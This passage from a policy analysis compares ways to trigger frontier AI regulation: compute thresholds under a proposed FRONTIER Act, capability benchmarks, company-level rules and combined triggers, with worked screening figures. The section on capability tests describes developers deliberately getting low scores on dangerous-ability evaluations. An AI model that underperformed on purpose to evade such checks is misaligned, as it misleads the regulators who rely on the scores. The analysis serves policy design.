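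The stronger objection is that dangerous models may need less compute. If the compute required falls to a third of its previous level each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 by the first review. The bill instructs the Under Secretary to set the threshold that best covers models posing catastrophic risk. But an Under Secretary who found that such models now fell below the threshold could only publish the finding, not act on it.

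The restriction also makes mistakes hard to reverse. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and a developer then found a way to build a dangerous model with 3 × 10^26 operations, only Congress could restore the old number. A cautious official might therefore never raise it, which would deny small companies the relief the power seems meant to give them. The Market Stability Reserve avoids this problem because it can remove allowances and put them back.

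States probably could not make the correction themselves. The bill would bar them from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, and Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. If California adopted the 10^25 threshold that Anthropic favours for large developers, the federal law would probably override it.

The Under Secretary's office might also struggle to do the reviews. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the position, with no budget and no hiring powers. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, gave similar work to an existing agency with $100 million a year and permission to pay technical experts above the usual government salary. The new office would have to write three sets of regulations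 within 180 days, before reviewing any thresholds. Congress could still add money, but the office could make little use of its power to revise thresholds without staff who can tell when they need revising.

### Other ways to choose

Capability tests are a closer proxy for harm than compute is, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for benchmarks and indicators of capability to supplement the threshold.

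But tests can find only the abilities they measure, and a score depends on how the tester runs the model. A developer that wanted a low score could give the model little time and few tools, much as carmakers prepared cars for laboratory tests.

How tempting it is to score badly on purpose depends on the test. Developers advertise their scores in mathematics and coding, so low scores there would lose them customers. No developer advertises a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, so low scores on that would lose them nothing. A trigger based on general benchmarks should therefore be harder to game than one based on tests of dangerous abilities, although tests of dangerous abilities measure the danger more directly.

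Another approach is to regulate the company instead of the model. Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan have argued for this. Such a rule could cover everything a large developer does, including research models it never sells and strong models trained with little compute. It would miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply.

A company could try to avoid such a rule by moving work into a separate firm, as American power companies shifted emissions to exempt plants. The FRONTIER Act makes this harder by counting the revenue and spending of affiliated companies together. Its definition of AI spending also ignores accounting treatment, so a developer couldn't get below $1 billion by spreading the cost of a data centre over several years.

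The definition also counts money spent on security and evaluation, which gives developers a small incentive to spend less on both. A developer that had spent $990 million in three years would cross the threshold by spending another $15 million on safety tests. Congress could remove this incentive by leaving those costs out of the total.

| Trigger | Known before training? | What it can miss | How a developer could game it |
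|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Dangerous models trained efficiently | Understate the count, or use methods that the count leaves out |
| Capability tests | No | Abilities that nobody tests | Run the test with little time or few tools |
| Company revenue or spending | Mostly | Small companies with cheap methods | Move work to a firm that looks independent |
| Case-by-case designation | Rarely | Models that regulators don't notice | Keep a model's abilities quiet |

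### Any test, or every test

Combining triggers helps only if meeting any one of them brings a company under the law, because the company must then avoid them all to escape. The first American rule on chip exports applied only to chips that met both of its conditions, so Nvidia escaped it by changing the one that was easier to change. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers have the same weakness, since a developer must meet all three conditions to be covered. A developer with $20 billion in revenue and $30 billion in AI spending would have no duties at all if it had never trained a model above 10^26 operations.

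The earlier screening example shows how much the choice matters. Of 200 models, 10 were dangerous, and the compute threshold caught 8 of them but also flagged 22 harmless ones. Suppose a benchmark test catches 7 of the dangerous models and also flags 22 harmless ones, and that the threshold and the test make their mistakes independently.

| Models examined | Dangerous models found | Harmless models flagged | Total examined |
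|---|---|---|---|
| Those that compute flags | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Those that either test flags | 9.4 | 41 | about 51 |
| Those that both tests flag | 5.6 | 2.5 | about 8 |

Examining every model that either test flags takes about 70% more work and misses 0.6 dangerous models on average instead of 2. Examining only the models that both tests flag takes much less work but misses 4.4. Flagging on either test makes sense when the first examination takes little effort, such as a short questionnaire, and requiring both makes sense when a flag leads directly to burdensome duties.

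The assumption that tests make independent mistakes is too optimistic for some pairs. A small company with efficient methods could fall below both a compute threshold and a spending threshold, so adding the second would do little to catch it. A benchmark test would complement a compute threshold better, because an efficient model still gets a high score. Regulators could use compute for early warning, then use benchmarks to catch finished models that the compute threshold had missed. The Commission could add benchmarks by delegated act under the same article that lets it move the threshold. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could not bring a model below 10^26 into scope, however well it scored.
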